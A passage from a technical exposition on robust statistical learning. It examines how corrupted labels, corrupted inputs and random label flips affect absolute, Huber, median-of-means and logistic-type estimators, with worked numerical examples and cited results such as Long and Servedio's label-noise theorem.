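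If the label instead moves down by d without crossing the line, the fitted model's loss falls by exactly τd and no other model's loss falls by more. The same holds for labels below the line, with 1 − τ in place of τ. The argument still holds with a convex penalty, because the penalty does not depend on the labels and the total stays convex.

Fitting a line y = wx with the absolute loss to five examples with x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and y = 1, 5, 6, 7, 11 gives a slope of w = 2. The last label, 11, lies just above the line's prediction of 10. Changing it to 11,000 leaves w at 2, but changing it to 9, which is below the line, lowers w to 1.8. Under the squared loss, changing the last label from 11 to 11,000 raises w from 2.04 to 1,001.

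Koenker also bounds the number of labels on each side of the fit. If the model has p parameters including a constant term, and no more than p labels lie exactly on the fit, the number N₋ of labels below it satisfies N₋ ≤ τn ≤ N₋ + p. With 100 labels, three parameters and τ = 0.9, between 87 and 90 labels lie below. The count includes corrupted labels, so if 5% of all labels are corrupted to extremely high values at random positions, the fitted 0.9 quantile has about 94.7% of the clean labels below it. When the noise has the same distribution at every input, this corruption shifts only the constant term of a large-sample fit and leaves the slopes correct.

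An adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt can do more damage. As a line through the origin swings far away from the clean labels, each clean example pulls it back with a force proportional to |x|. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the 29% of examples with the largest |x| supply half of the total force, so corrupting their labels is enough to break the absolute-loss fit. The exact share is 1 − 1/√2, which *Robust Regression in R* (Fox and Weisberg, 2018) gives as the breakdown point of regression with the absolute loss. This share depends on the distribution of the inputs, and the same calculation gives 24% for Gaussian inputs. If the adversary can also corrupt inputs, one example is enough.

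### The Huber loss between mean and median

The median ignores how far each label is from it, which protects it from extreme labels but discards information from ordinary ones. For normally distributed labels, the median's variance is 57% higher than the mean's. The Huber loss is r²/2 up to the threshold δ and a straight line beyond it, so it uses the distance for small residuals and ignores it for large ones.

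When δ exceeds every residual, the fit is the least-squares fit. As δ shrinks to zero, the loss divided by δ approaches |r|, and the fit approaches the absolute-loss fit. The same-side argument still works in part. A label whose residual is above δ can move to any value that keeps the residual above δ without changing the fit.

*Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992, reprinted from 1964) considers labels that mostly follow a normal distribution but partly follow an unknown one. It finds the most robust estimators of the centre in this setting, which lie between the sample mean and the sample median. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) explains that these estimators are judged by their variance in large samples. With a suitable threshold, the Huber estimate has the lowest worst-case variance among all estimates that shift by the same amount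 as the labels when all the labels shift together. The contamination must be symmetric around the centre, because otherwise the estimate no longer converges to the centre.

The trade-off follows from the large-sample variance of an M-estimate, which for a single constant is

(mean squared slope)/(n × curvature²).

For the Huber loss, the curvature is the share of labels within δ of the estimate. An outlier beyond the threshold adds δ² to the sum of squared slopes and nothing to the curvature. If 10% of the labels are extreme, half on each side, the best threshold is 1.14σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean labels. The estimate's variance is then 1.49σ²/n, compared with 1.94σ²/n for the median, while the mean's variance has no upper bound.

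### Chinot's bound for Gaussian inputs

Chinot applies the general theorem to linear regression with the Huber loss. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the clean noise is symmetric and independent of the inputs. With high probability, the error in predictions is at most of order

(δ/α) × (√(tr Σ/N) + |O|/N),

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the input's coordinates. Here α is a lower bound on the probability that the clean noise lies within δ − 18r of zero, and r is the error bound itself.

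The factor δ/α comes from the product AL. For the Huber loss, the Lipschitz constant L is δ, and the curvature of the expected loss is the probability that a label lies within δ of the prediction. This probability is at least α for models near f*, which gives A = 4/α. For the quantile loss, the corresponding lower bound is on the density at a point, because that loss has a single corner where the Huber loss has a curved region.

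For standardised inputs, tr Σ is p, the number of inputs. For other inputs, the trace cannot be the right quantity, because dividing every input by 10 divides the trace by 100 without changing the set of linear models or their predictions. This rescaling does not change the rank of Σ, which Chinot and colleagues use in a related result. The rank also equals p unless some inputs are exact linear combinations of others.

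Standard Cauchy noise shows how little the bound asks of the clean labels. The mean of 10,000 such labels is as widely scattered as a single label, so averaging does not help. But half of the labels lie within 1 of the centre, and the Huber loss needs only that sort of concentration. The probability that the noise lies within t of zero is (2/π) arctan t. For α = 1/4, t has to be at least tan(π/8) = 0.414. Chinot sets δ to twice this value, 0.83, so δ/α is 3.3 and the error is of order

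3.3 × (√(p/N) + |O|/N).

For a single constant fitted to 10,000 labels, the variance formula gives this Huber estimate a standard error of 0.016. If 2% of the labels are extremely high, the estimate shifts by about 0.04.

The theorem requires a much larger and cleaner sample than those figures suggest. Since 18r can be at most 0.414, r can be at most 0.023. Even if the unspecified constant in the error bound were 1, both √(p/N) and |O|/N would have to be at most 1/144, or 0.7%. With 25 inputs, the limit on √(p/N) requires at least 518,400 examples. The factor of 18 comes from a loose estimate of how heavy the tails of a Gaussian model's predictions are. Using the exact value reduces the factor to 3.5, which raises the limit to 3.6% and lowers the required sample to 19,200.

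The bound also gives little help in choosing δ. For normal noise, δ/α is smallest when δ is close to zero, where the Huber estimate approaches the median, which has the largest sampling error of all the Huber estimates. The proof treats every example as if its loss had a slope of magnitude δ. At δ = 3σ, the bound multiplies √(p/N) by about 3σ, while the fit's actual sampling error is close to σ√(p/N), the same as for least squares.

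### Choosing the threshold

The next table compares thresholds for fitting a single constant to normal labels with standard deviation σ. The second column gives the extra variance on clean data relative to the mean. The third gives the shift when 10% of the labels are extremely high.

| Threshold δ | Additional variance on clean data | Shift from 10% high outliers |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (median) | 57% | 0.14σ |
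| 0.5σ | 26% | 0.15σ |
| σ | 11% | 0.16σ |
| 1.345σ | 5% | 0.18σ |
| 2σ | 1% | 0.23σ |
| 3σ | under 0.1% | 0.33σ |
| no threshold (mean) | none | unlimited |

Fox and Weisberg describe 1.345σ as the usual Huber threshold because it gives 95% efficiency, meaning that the estimator's variance on clean normal data is about 5% above the minimum. Compared with the median, this threshold removes most of the excess variance and adds only 0.04σ to the shift. Raising the threshold above 2σ reduces the variance by almost nothing, and the shift keeps growing.

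The rule requires an estimate of σ that outliers cannot distort. A common one is the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745, which equals σ for normal noise. For the clerk's entries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500, the absolute residuals around the median are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 497. Their median is 1, which gives an estimated σ of 1.48, a threshold of 1.99 and a Huber estimate of 3. The ordinary standard deviation of the five entries is 222, which would give a threshold of 299 and a Huber estimate of 77.

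The breakdown point of Huber's estimate is 1/2 for every threshold δ. Each corrupted label contributes at most δ to the slope of the total loss, and far from the data each clean label contributes δ in the opposite direction, so half of the labels must be corrupted to move the estimate arbitrarily far. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives this value and notes that losses whose slope returns to zero generally have a lower breakdown point. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) proves essentially the same limit for a Huber-type centre of a sample of distributions.

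Huber regression tolerates less contamination when there are many parameters relative to the number of examples. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) studies regressions in which the number of examples is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters. The best threshold then depends on that multiple as well as on the contaminated share. With two examples per parameter, the worst-case variance becomes infinite at about 19% contamination, even with the best threshold. In simulations with 5% contamination, the standard error stayed bounded as the outliers grew, but it became very large when contamination was near 19%.

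The Huber loss limits the pull of outliers but does not remove it. Fox and Weisberg show this by predicting the prestige of 45 occupations from income and education. Two occupations, ministers and railroad conductors, lower the estimated effect of income. The income coefficient is 0.60 with least squares, 0.70 with the Huber loss, and 0.87 with least squares after removing both occupations.

### Skewed noise needs a larger threshold

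Chinot's bound assumes symmetric noise so that f* is the true regression line. If the noise is skewed, a fixed threshold cuts off more of one tail than of the other, and the Huber fit converges to something other than the mean of the labels. Feng and Wu (2020), in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, construct mean-zero noise for which this happens at every fixed δ. Its median is −0.25, and the half above the median lies at an average distance of 1 from it, while the half below lies at an average distance of 0.5. The Huber estimate converges to −0.12 with δ = 1 and to −0.02 with δ = 3.

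Feng and Wu therefore let the threshold δ grow with the sample size n. Their bound on the squared error has one term for bias, which falls as δ grows, and another for sampling error, which rises. In the simplest case, where the labels have finite variance and the models are very smooth, the bound is of order 1/δ + δ/n. The terms balance at δ = √n, or 100 for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and units. Their results also cover labels with infinite variance if some moment of order above 1 is finite, but the error then shrinks more slowly.

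Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, adapt the threshold to the sample size, the number of inputs and the moments of the noise. They find that performance changes sharply depending on whether the noise has finite variance. If it does, large errors in the fit are about as rare as with light-tailed noise, but otherwise only a slower rate of convergence is possible.

Both results deal with heavy tails, where extreme labels become rarer the further out they lie. If a fixed share of labels is arbitrary, letting the threshold δ grow with the sample size removes the protection, because the shift is roughly δ|O|/N. With 1% corruption, the shift is about 1 when N = 10,000 and δ = 100, and about 10 when N = 1,000,000 and δ = 1,000.

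When the noise is skewed and some labels are corrupted, the Huber threshold δ has to stay finite. Suppose the model is a single constant, the clean labels have standard deviation σ, and a small share ε of the labels is corrupted. Cutting off the tails biases the estimate by at most about σ²/(4δ), and corruption adds about δε. The sum is smallest at δ = σ/(2√ε), where it equals σ√ε. For 1% corruption, this gives a threshold of 5σ, and the error can reach about 0.1σ. If the noise were known to be normal, a threshold of 1.345σ would keep the shift in the estimate to about 0.017σ.

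## Corrupted inputs defeat convex Lipschitz losses

In a linear model, an example's gradient is the slope of the loss times the input x, and a Lipschitz loss bounds only the slope. The bound 2LR/(λn) on how far one example can move a penalised fit therefore grows with R, the length of the longest input. If a corrupted input can have length 5n, the bound becomes 10L/λ, which does not shrink as the data set grows.

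### One shifted input

Chinot and colleagues prove that a single corrupted input can ruin a fit with the absolute loss, even when every label is exact. Their inputs X₁, …, X_N are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and each label is Y_i = t*·X_i. An adversary adds a vector v to X₁ without changing its label, where v has length at least c₂N and points within 60 degrees of t* or −t*. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−c₀N), the fitted vector then differs from t* by at least a quarter of the length of t*. The constants c₀ and c₂ are unspecified.

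The proof compares the average loss at t = 0 with the average loss near t*. Suppose N = 1,000, t* has length 1 and v has length 5,000. The model t = 0 predicts zero for every input, so the shift does not change its loss. Its average loss is the average size of the labels, which is about 0.80 and with high probability below 1.20.

If t is within 1/4 of t*, then v·t differs from v·t* by at most 1,250. Since v·t* has size at least 2,500, v·t has size at least 1,250. The loss on the corrupted example is therefore at least 1,250 minus a correction of at most a quarter of the length of X₁, which is small as long as the number of inputs is at most of order N. After division by N, this loss adds about 1.25 to the average. The average loss is then higher everywhere in the ball around t* than at zero, so the minimiser must lie outside the ball.

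Suppose we fit y = wx to 1,000 examples that lie on the line y = x, with standard normal inputs, and one of them is the point (1, 1). The absolute loss pulls w towards each example's ratio y/x with force |x|. The other 999 examples pull towards w = 1 with a total force of about 797. If we corrupt the point's input from 1 to 700, its pull is too weak to move the fit, and w stays at 1. If we change the input to 1,000 instead, the corrupted example outweighs all the others and w drops to 0.001. The Huber loss with δ = 1 also fails in this case, giving a slope below 0.002.

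The label in this example is correct, so the only damage is that the fit loses the true slope. If the label is also corrupted, to a million, the fitted slope becomes 1,000. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, cite classical results showing that one example with a corrupted input and label can have an unbounded effect on a convex M-estimator.

### Clean inputs with a rare group

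Corrupted labels alone can also cause large prediction errors if the inputs are spread very unevenly. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) consider clean inputs of length at most R, labels that are each corrupted at random with probability η, and noise with standard deviation 1. When R is at least 1/η, they construct, for any convex loss, a case in which the minimiser has a mean squared prediction error of at least η³R/40, even with unlimited data.

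In their construction, the true slope is 0. Almost all inputs equal 1, and a share η/(10R) equal −R. The adversary replaces a share η of the labels at x = 1 with R + 1 and leaves all the labels at x = −R clean. (For an asymmetric loss, the adversary may need to use −R − 1 instead.) The inputs at −R are large but rare, so under a loss with Lipschitz constant L, their gradient pulling the slope back toward 0 is at most ηL/10. Under the absolute loss, the gradient from the outliers is ten times that bound.

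With η = 0.1, the pulls balance when the clean labels at x = 1 supply the remaining 0.09. This happens at w = 0.126 for any R, so the error is 0.126 on ordinary inputs and 0.126R on the rare ones.

| R | Share of inputs at −R | Average absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Squared distance divided by excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.127 | 0.18 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.127 | 0.42 | 23 |
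| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.127 | 1.26 | 211 |

The squared loss gives more influence to the rare group, but also to the outliers. At R = 1,000 it gives w = 9.1 and a root-mean-square error of 30. Chen and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because a convex loss has to look roughly like the absolute loss to resist outliers, and the absolute loss is not very sensitive to large errors on rare inputs.

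This result is consistent with Chinot's theorem, under which corrupted labels add an error of order AL|O|/N, because the theorem assumes that predictions have light tails or stay within a fixed range near f*. The rare group violates both conditions as R grows. As a consequence, the Bernstein constant A must be at least as large as the ratio in the last column of the table. The result also depends on how error is measured. Chen and colleagues note that a modified version of Chinot's proof would bound the average absolute error without a condition on the tails of the inputs. In the table, that error stays at 0.127, while the root-mean-square error grows with R.

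Chen and colleagues also give a method whose error, with enough data, is of order ησ√log(1/η) and does not depend on R. It alternates between fitting weighted least squares and choosing new weights that favour examples with small residuals. The weighted inputs must keep nearly all of their original spread in every direction, so the procedure cannot discard the rare group. The uncorrupted examples meet this condition because the corruption falls at random positions. Each round has to solve a semidefinite program, which takes much more computation than an ordinary regression. The method fails when more than a third of the labels are corrupted, and for those cases Chen and colleagues use another that takes even more computation.

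### What no method can do

If the adversary can change inputs as well, some assumption about the clean inputs is necessary. Chen and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the (x, y) pairs are (0, 0) and the other 10% are (1, w), where w is either B or −B. The adversary changes a tenth of all the pairs from (0, 0) to (1, −w). Whichever value w has, the data then consist of 80% zeros, 10% at (1, B) and 10% at (1, −B). No method can tell the two cases apart, so in one of them its mean squared error is at least B²/10.

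All the remedies below therefore assume something about the clean inputs, such as bounded moments in every direction, which rules out features that appear in only a few examples.

### Limiting or downweighting the inputs

The simplest remedy is to limit the length of the inputs. A Gaussian kernel does so automatically, though corrupted inputs still control the predictions near them. For a linear model, we can shorten every input above some length. In the example with one input variable, shortening all inputs to at most 3 turns the corrupted point (1000, 1) into (3, 1). Its pull falls from 1,000 to 3 and the fitted slope returns to 1. But shortening a correct input breaks its relationship with its label. A clean point (10, 10) would become (3, 10), as if its label were corrupted. A Lipschitz loss can tolerate a few such points, but the remedy fails if many clean inputs are long.

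Mallows-type estimators instead give less weight to inputs with large norm, which loses information when those inputs are correct. With a single standard normal input and independent noise, weighting each example by 1/|x| when |x| exceeds 1 raises the variance of the fitted slope by 11%. Discarding the 4.6% of examples with |x| above 2 raises it by 35%.

Length is also a poor guide to corruption when inputs have many coordinates. A standard Gaussian vector with 100 coordinates has a length of about 10. An adversary can give 7.5% of the examples inputs of length 10 that all point in one direction u. Along u, these examples can contribute 0.075 × 10 = 0.75 to the gradient of the average absolute loss, while the clean examples can offset at most 0.925 × 0.80 = 0.74. The adversary can therefore move the absolute-loss fit arbitrarily far by choosing the labels, although no input is unusually long.

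### Filtering and trimming

The corrupted inputs in this attack do stand out in the direction u, where the corrupted data have a mean square of 8.4, while the clean inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Pensia and colleagues therefore filter the inputs before the regression, repeatedly removing examples until the remaining inputs have about the expected variance in every direction. They then minimize the Huber loss on the remaining examples. They show that getting close to the expected variance is enough for the classical estimators to work, and that the filter does not remove too many clean examples.

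For Gaussian inputs with known covariance, a corrupted share ε and a fixed confidence level, the error of the filtered Huber fit is of order

σ(√(p/N) + ε√log(1/ε)).

With 5% of examples corrupted, the second term is 0.087σ. The corresponding term for corrupted labels alone is of order 0.05σ, so allowing corrupted inputs as well adds little to the error bound. The method requires the covariance of the clean inputs to identify directions with too much variance. If the covariance is only known to lie between half and twice the identity matrix, the guarantee weakens to σ√ε, or 0.22σ. Pensia and colleagues also assume that the noise is independent of the inputs.

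Trimming discards examples with extreme values or large residuals. For a single mean, *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (2023) defines the trimmed mean as the average after removing the k largest and k smallest values. With k = 1, the clerk's entries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500 give 3. A larger k makes the estimate more robust but more biased when the data are skewed. For example, the correct values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 have a mean of 2 but a trimmed mean of 0.

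In regression, least trimmed squares minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. For the line y = x with one corrupted input, setting h = 999 gives a perfect solution at w = 1, where only the corrupted example has a nonzero residual. But the trimmed objective is not convex, and a procedure that alternates between dropping the example with the largest residual and refitting can miss this solution. If it starts from the absolute-loss fit, w = 0.001, the corrupted example lies on the fitted line, so the procedure drops a clean example with a large |x| instead. Refitting gives w = 0.002, and the procedure stays there. *RobustLDS* cites guarantees for a fast thresholding version, but they require the inputs to be well spread within every large subset of the data, and one enormous input violates this condition.

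### Median-of-means

Median-of-means estimation randomly splits the data into K equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A corrupted value can spoil only the average of the block that contains it. The estimate is the mean when K = 1 and the median when K = N, the number of data points.

Chinot and colleagues extend the idea from means to models. The target f* has the lowest expected loss, so no rival g beats it on average. Their estimator, called minmax median-of-means, looks for a model that comes closest to having this property in a typical block:

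1. Split the N examples into K equal blocks.
2. For a candidate f and a rival g, compute the average of loss(f) − loss(g) within each block.
3. Take the median of these K averages. A positive median means that g does better in a typical block.
4. For each candidate f, find the rival g with the largest median.
5. Choose the candidate for which this largest median is smallest.

With K = 1 the procedure reduces to empirical risk minimisation. In the noiseless example with one shifted input, five blocks are enough to recover t* exactly. Four of the blocks are clean, and t* has zero loss on them, so no other candidate can have a lower average loss there. The median across blocks of t*'s average loss minus any other candidate's is therefore at most zero. Every other candidate has a higher loss than t* on all four clean blocks, so its largest median difference is positive.

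The theorem allows up to 3N/7 outliers and assumes nothing about their inputs or labels. The clean examples must be independent, but their inputs only need a few finite moments instead of light tails. The number of blocks K must be at least 7|O|/3, so that at most three sevenths of the blocks contain an outlier. With probability at least 1 − e^(−K/2016), the distance from f* is then at most the larger of a clean-data rate and

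AL√(864K/N).

If we choose the smallest allowed K, this second term is about 45AL√(|O|/N). The square root arises because more outliers require more blocks, each with fewer examples, which makes the block averages noisier. For a model at distance r from f*, the difference in average loss within a block fluctuates by about Lr√(K/N), whereas the expected advantage of f* is at least r²/A. So f* reliably has the lower average loss in a block only if r is larger than about AL√(K/N).

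Chinot points out that this is worse than necessary in sparse regression with light-tailed inputs, where the best possible dependence is |O|/N. With 100 outliers among 10,000 examples, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. For ordinary regression with 25 inputs and 10,000 examples, the median-of-means error stays of the same order as on clean data for up to about 25 outliers. With the Huber loss and clean inputs, the limit was 500 corrupted labels.

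The square root is partly a result of assuming so little. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) studies how well a single mean can be estimated when an adversary inspects the data and replaces a fraction α of it. If the clean distribution is only known to have finite variance, every method has a worst-case error of at least order √α, and median-of-means achieves this. For light-tailed distributions, its error improves to order α^(2/3), but the trimmed mean does better, with order α√log(1/α). At α = 0.01, these three rates are 0.1, 0.046 and 0.021. For a class of symmetric distributions that includes the Gaussian, median-of-means reaches order α.

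For linear models with unrestricted weights, the theorem also allows far fewer than 3N/7 outliers. It requires the Bernstein condition at a distance of at least AL√(864K/N), and for a Lipschitz loss the condition cannot hold beyond AL. K can therefore be at most N/864, which limits the outliers to N/2016, or four in a sample of 10,000. A confidence level of 95% requires K to be at least 6,040 and N at least 5.2 million. These constants come from the proof, and in simulations the method tolerates far more outliers. Chinot and colleagues also have a version without the Bernstein condition, but it bounds only the excess risk, and generally at a slower rate.

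### Computing the estimator

The minmax problem is hard to solve because a median of block averages is not a convex function of the model, even when the loss is convex. Chinot and colleagues use an approximate algorithm that keeps two models, a candidate and a rival. At each step it finds the block with the median loss and updates both models with gradient steps on that block alone. With fixed blocks the algorithm can get stuck at the minimum of a single block's loss, so they draw new random blocks at every step. They know of no proven convergence rate for this kind of algorithm. The user also has to choose K without knowing the number of outliers. A data-driven choice exists in theory, but it requires knowing A and the clean-data rate.

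Mathieu and Minsker (2019), in *Excess risk bounds in robust empirical risk minimization*, argue that earlier median-of-means methods are either intractable or have practical algorithms without strong guarantees. They replace the median of the block averages with a smoother centre based on a Huber-type loss. The excess risk due to outliers is then of order (|O|/N)^(2/3) when the losses have finite variance and (|O|/N)^(3/4) when they have four moments. A second fitting step near the first solution lowers it to |O|/N. These bounds are for the exact minimiser, but the objective is still not convex and the gradient descent they use looks for local minima.

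### Recent algorithms for corrupted inputs and labels

Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a nearly linear-time algorithm for Gaussian inputs with known covariance that achieves the optimal order of error, σ(√(p/N) + ε), even when both inputs and labels are corrupted. Convex Lipschitz losses achieve the same order when only the labels are corrupted.

Unknown covariance makes the problem much harder. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaussian inputs whose variance differs between directions by a factor of up to κ. Earlier polynomial-time methods achieve an error of order σε log(1/ε) for any κ, but they need about p²/ε² examples, partly because they first estimate the whole covariance matrix. The paper's algorithm needs about p/ε⁴ examples and runs in nearly linear time when κ is moderate. Its error is of order σ√(εκ), and it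 works only if εκ is small.

For ε = 0.01 and κ = 10, the new algorithm's error is of order 0.32σ, compared with 0.046σ for the older, slower methods. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new algorithm needs fewer examples than the older methods only when the number of inputs, p, exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 here. With 100 inputs, the formulas give 10 billion examples for the new algorithm and 100 million for the older methods.

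Adil and colleagues give evidence that these drawbacks are hard to avoid. They show that any efficient statistical query algorithm with an error well below σ√(εκ) needs at least one query that takes on the order of p² examples to answer, ignoring factors that depend on ε and κ. When εκ is large, a second lower bound suggests that efficient methods may need at least about the smaller of pε²κ² and ε²p² examples to do much better than always predicting zero.

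## Random label flips can defeat a linear classifier despite bounded slope

Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that random label flips can reduce a linear classifier to guessing, even though they look milder than the attacks above. Let η now stand for the flip rate, the probability that a label has the wrong sign. For every η between 0 and 1/2 and every loss in a broad convex family, there are four examples that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but the linear model with the lowest expected loss under flipped labels misclassifies two of them.

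The family, which Long and Servedio call convex potentials, contains every loss that is convex in the margin, never increases, has a continuous slope that is negative at margin zero, and approaches zero as the margin grows. It includes the logistic loss, with L = 1, and the exponential loss, which is not Lipschitz. Long and Servedio were studying boosting, where each input coordinate is the output of a weak classifier and the fitted weights are votes.

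### Four examples

All four examples have the clean label +1, and γ is a small positive number:

- one "large-margin" example at (1, 0)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)
- two "penalisers", both at (γ, −γ).

The weight vector (1, 0) classifies all of them correctly. A weight vector (a, b) predicts a for the large-margin example, γ(a + 5b) for the puller and γ(a − b) for the penalisers, so it classifies the penalisers correctly only if a is greater than b.

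Take γ = 0.05, a flip rate of 10% and the logistic loss. In a very large sample, nine tenths of the copies of each example have the label +1 and pull its prediction f up, while the rest pull it down. The net upward pull on f per copy is 0.9 − P, where P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) is the model's probability of the label +1. The pull on each weight is this number times the matching input coordinate.

The best model that ignores the second coordinate has a = 3.04 and b = 0. Under this model, the puller and the two penalisers all have the prediction 0.15, and each pulls its prediction up with force 0.36. The puller's second coordinate is 0.25, so it pushes b up with force 0.09. The penalisers' second coordinate is −0.05, so together they push b down with force 0.036, and b rises. As b rises, the puller's prediction improves and its pull weakens, while the penalisers' predictions get worse and their pull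 strengthens. The forces balance at a = 2.92 and b = 3.54, where the penalisers' prediction has fallen to −0.03.

A larger a would classify the penalisers correctly, and both they and the puller push a upwards. But their first coordinate is only 0.05, so their combined force on a is 0.049. The large-margin example pushes a down with the same force. Its correct copies have margin 2.92 and exert little force, while its flipped copies have margin −2.92, where the slope is almost at its maximum of 1. As before, the gradient is the slope times the input. All the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, but the large-margin input is 14 times as long as a penaliser.

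### One best margin for every example

With flip rate η, the pull at an example vanishes when P = 1 − η, which happens at the prediction

log((1 − η)/η).

This is the best margin for every example, and it equals 2.20 at η = 0.1 and 0.20 at η = 0.45. A linear model cannot give all four examples that margin. At η = 0.1, the large-margin example requires a = 2.20, while the other three require a = 44 and b = 0. Clean labels create no such conflict, because scaling up any separating weight vector increases every margin without limit.

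The table gives the fitted predictions for γ = 0.05.

| Flip rate | Best margin | Large-margin example | Puller | Penalisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 7.05 | 1.30 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.92 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

At a flip rate of 5%, the fit still classifies everything correctly, so with fewer flips it fails only at a smaller γ. The logistic fit fails when γ is below 0.057 at a flip rate of 10%, below 0.040 at 5%, and below 0.0085 at 1%. The theorem holds for every flip rate because γ may depend on the rate. For a fixed data set, a low enough flip rate may do no damage.

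The hinge loss is outside the family because it has a corner, but it fails on the same data. With γ = 0.05 and 10% flips, minimising the expected hinge loss gives predictions of 1 for the large-margin example, 1 for the puller and −0.14 for the penalisers.

### How special the example is

Since every clean label is +1, a model with an offset could solve the problem by always predicting 2.20, which is ideal for all four examples. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, note that the result requires a model without an offset. But an offset no longer helps if each example (x, +1) is given a mirror image (−x, −1), as Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) do in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* The average loss is then the same for an offset and its negative, so by convexity an offset of zero is optimal and the fit is as bad as before.

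Stopping the fitting procedure early does not help either. Boosting can change one weight at a time, always the one that reduces the loss fastest. Long and Servedio rotate the four points around the origin until the minimiser lies on a coordinate axis, and show that the procedure then reaches it in the first step.

They also consider a fixed limit on the sum of the absolute weights, using two positive examples, (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), with the first counted slightly more. When γ is small, all predictions are close to zero, where the loss is almost linear. The fitted classifier then has all the weight the limit allows on the first coordinate, so it misclassifies the second example. The same calculation gives the same fit without any label flips, so in this case the limit on the weights causes the failure.

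The inputs in the main example are very lopsided. If the inputs were standard Gaussian and the clean labels were the sign of w·x, random flips would not change the direction of a logistic fit, by the same symmetry as in the earlier attack on logistic regression.

### Why the finite-sample guarantee does not apply

Chinot's theorem bounds the error from corrupted labels by a multiple of AL|O|/N. It does not rule out this failure, even with L = 1 and a tenth of the labels flipped, because it requires A to be finite, and here A is infinite. Doubling a separating weight vector lowers the logistic loss of every clean example, so the expected clean loss has no minimiser, as Long and Servedio (2021) point out in *The perils of being unhinged*. The target predictor f* would need infinite predictions, and for the logistic loss A grows exponentially with the size of the predictions.

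The hinge loss has no finite A here either, because every clean label is certain and predictions can then overshoot at no cost.

With flipped labels, however, Long and Servedio show that every loss in their family has a minimiser. Alquier and colleagues treat corruption as part of the distribution, and their theorem concerns convergence to this minimiser. More data then bring the fit closer to (2.92, 3.54), which misclassifies half of the examples.

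### Clipping gradients

Gradient clipping, often used in neural network training, is an obvious way to limit the influence of flipped examples further. It shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ. For a linear model trained on one example at a time, the gradient has length |slope| × ‖x‖, so clipping limits the slope to τ/‖x‖. Menon and colleagues show that training then behaves exactly as if the loss continued as a straight line from the point where its slope reaches that limit.

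The limit depends on the length of the input, so clipping restrains long inputs more than short ones. This would help on the four examples. With γ = 0.05, 10% flips and τ = 0.05, the large-margin example could push a down with a force of at most 0.005, and the fit would classify all four correctly. The protection disappears if all inputs have the same length. We can make the lengths equal by replacing each example with two copies that have a third coordinate, positive in one and negative in the other, with its size chosen so that every input has length 1. By symmetry and convexity, the best weight on the third coordinate is zero, which leaves the original problem.

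When input lengths are equal, clipping amounts to capping the slope of the loss itself. The result is a Huberised loss. For the logistic loss and a cap τ below 1, it is

- log(1 + e^(−m)) if m > −log(τ/(1 − τ))
- −τm − log(1 − τ) − τ log(τ/(1 − τ)) otherwise.

Capping the slope at τ = 0.5 leaves the logistic loss unchanged for positive margins and makes it a straight line of slope −0.5 for negative ones. The Lipschitz constant L falls from 1 to 0.5, but the loss is still a convex potential, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies. Menon and colleagues conclude that for any cap there is a separable data set on which, after random label flips, the linear classifier that minimizes the capped loss does no better than guessing.

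Lowering the cap does not consistently help. At a flip rate of 10%, the plain logistic fit fails on the four examples when γ is below 0.057. This threshold falls to 0.043 with τ = 0.5 but rises to 0.052 with τ = 0.1. A logistic loss with a very low cap is a straight line over a wide range of margins and then flattens out, so apart from its scale it resembles the hinge loss, which also has a threshold of 0.052.

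In practice, clipping usually acts on the average gradient of a whole batch of examples, which no change to the loss can reproduce. Menon and colleagues also expect Huberised losses to fail less badly in practice, where data are often more benign and models are often nonlinear.

### Losses that flips only rescale

Some losses make random flips harmless for any class of models. Suppose that

loss(m) + loss(−m) = C

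for every margin m, where C is a constant. A flip turns margin m into −m, so the expected loss of an example with clean margin m is

(1 − η) loss(m) + η loss(−m) = (1 − η) loss(m) + η(C − loss(m)) = (1 − 2η) loss(m) + ηC.

Averaging over examples gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2η) × clean risk + ηC.

Since η is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so the model with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk, and finding it doesn't require knowing η. This argument uses expected losses. In a finite sample, the flips still add random error, which matters more as η approaches 1/2 because the factor shrinks.

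No logistic or hinge-type loss can satisfy the condition loss(m) + loss(−m) = C. If the loss is convex, then C − loss(−m) is concave. The condition makes this equal to loss(m), so the loss is both convex and concave, and therefore a straight line. Apart from scaling and added constants, the only useful convex choice is 1 − m. Van Rooyen and colleagues call it the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without its flat part. It is Lipschitz with L = 1. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it because it takes negative values, which let a large positive margin lower an example's loss by as much as it raises the loss of a flipped copy.

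The reward has no limit, so the model needs a penalty or a bound on its weights. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the gradient vanishes at

w = (1/λ) × average of yx.

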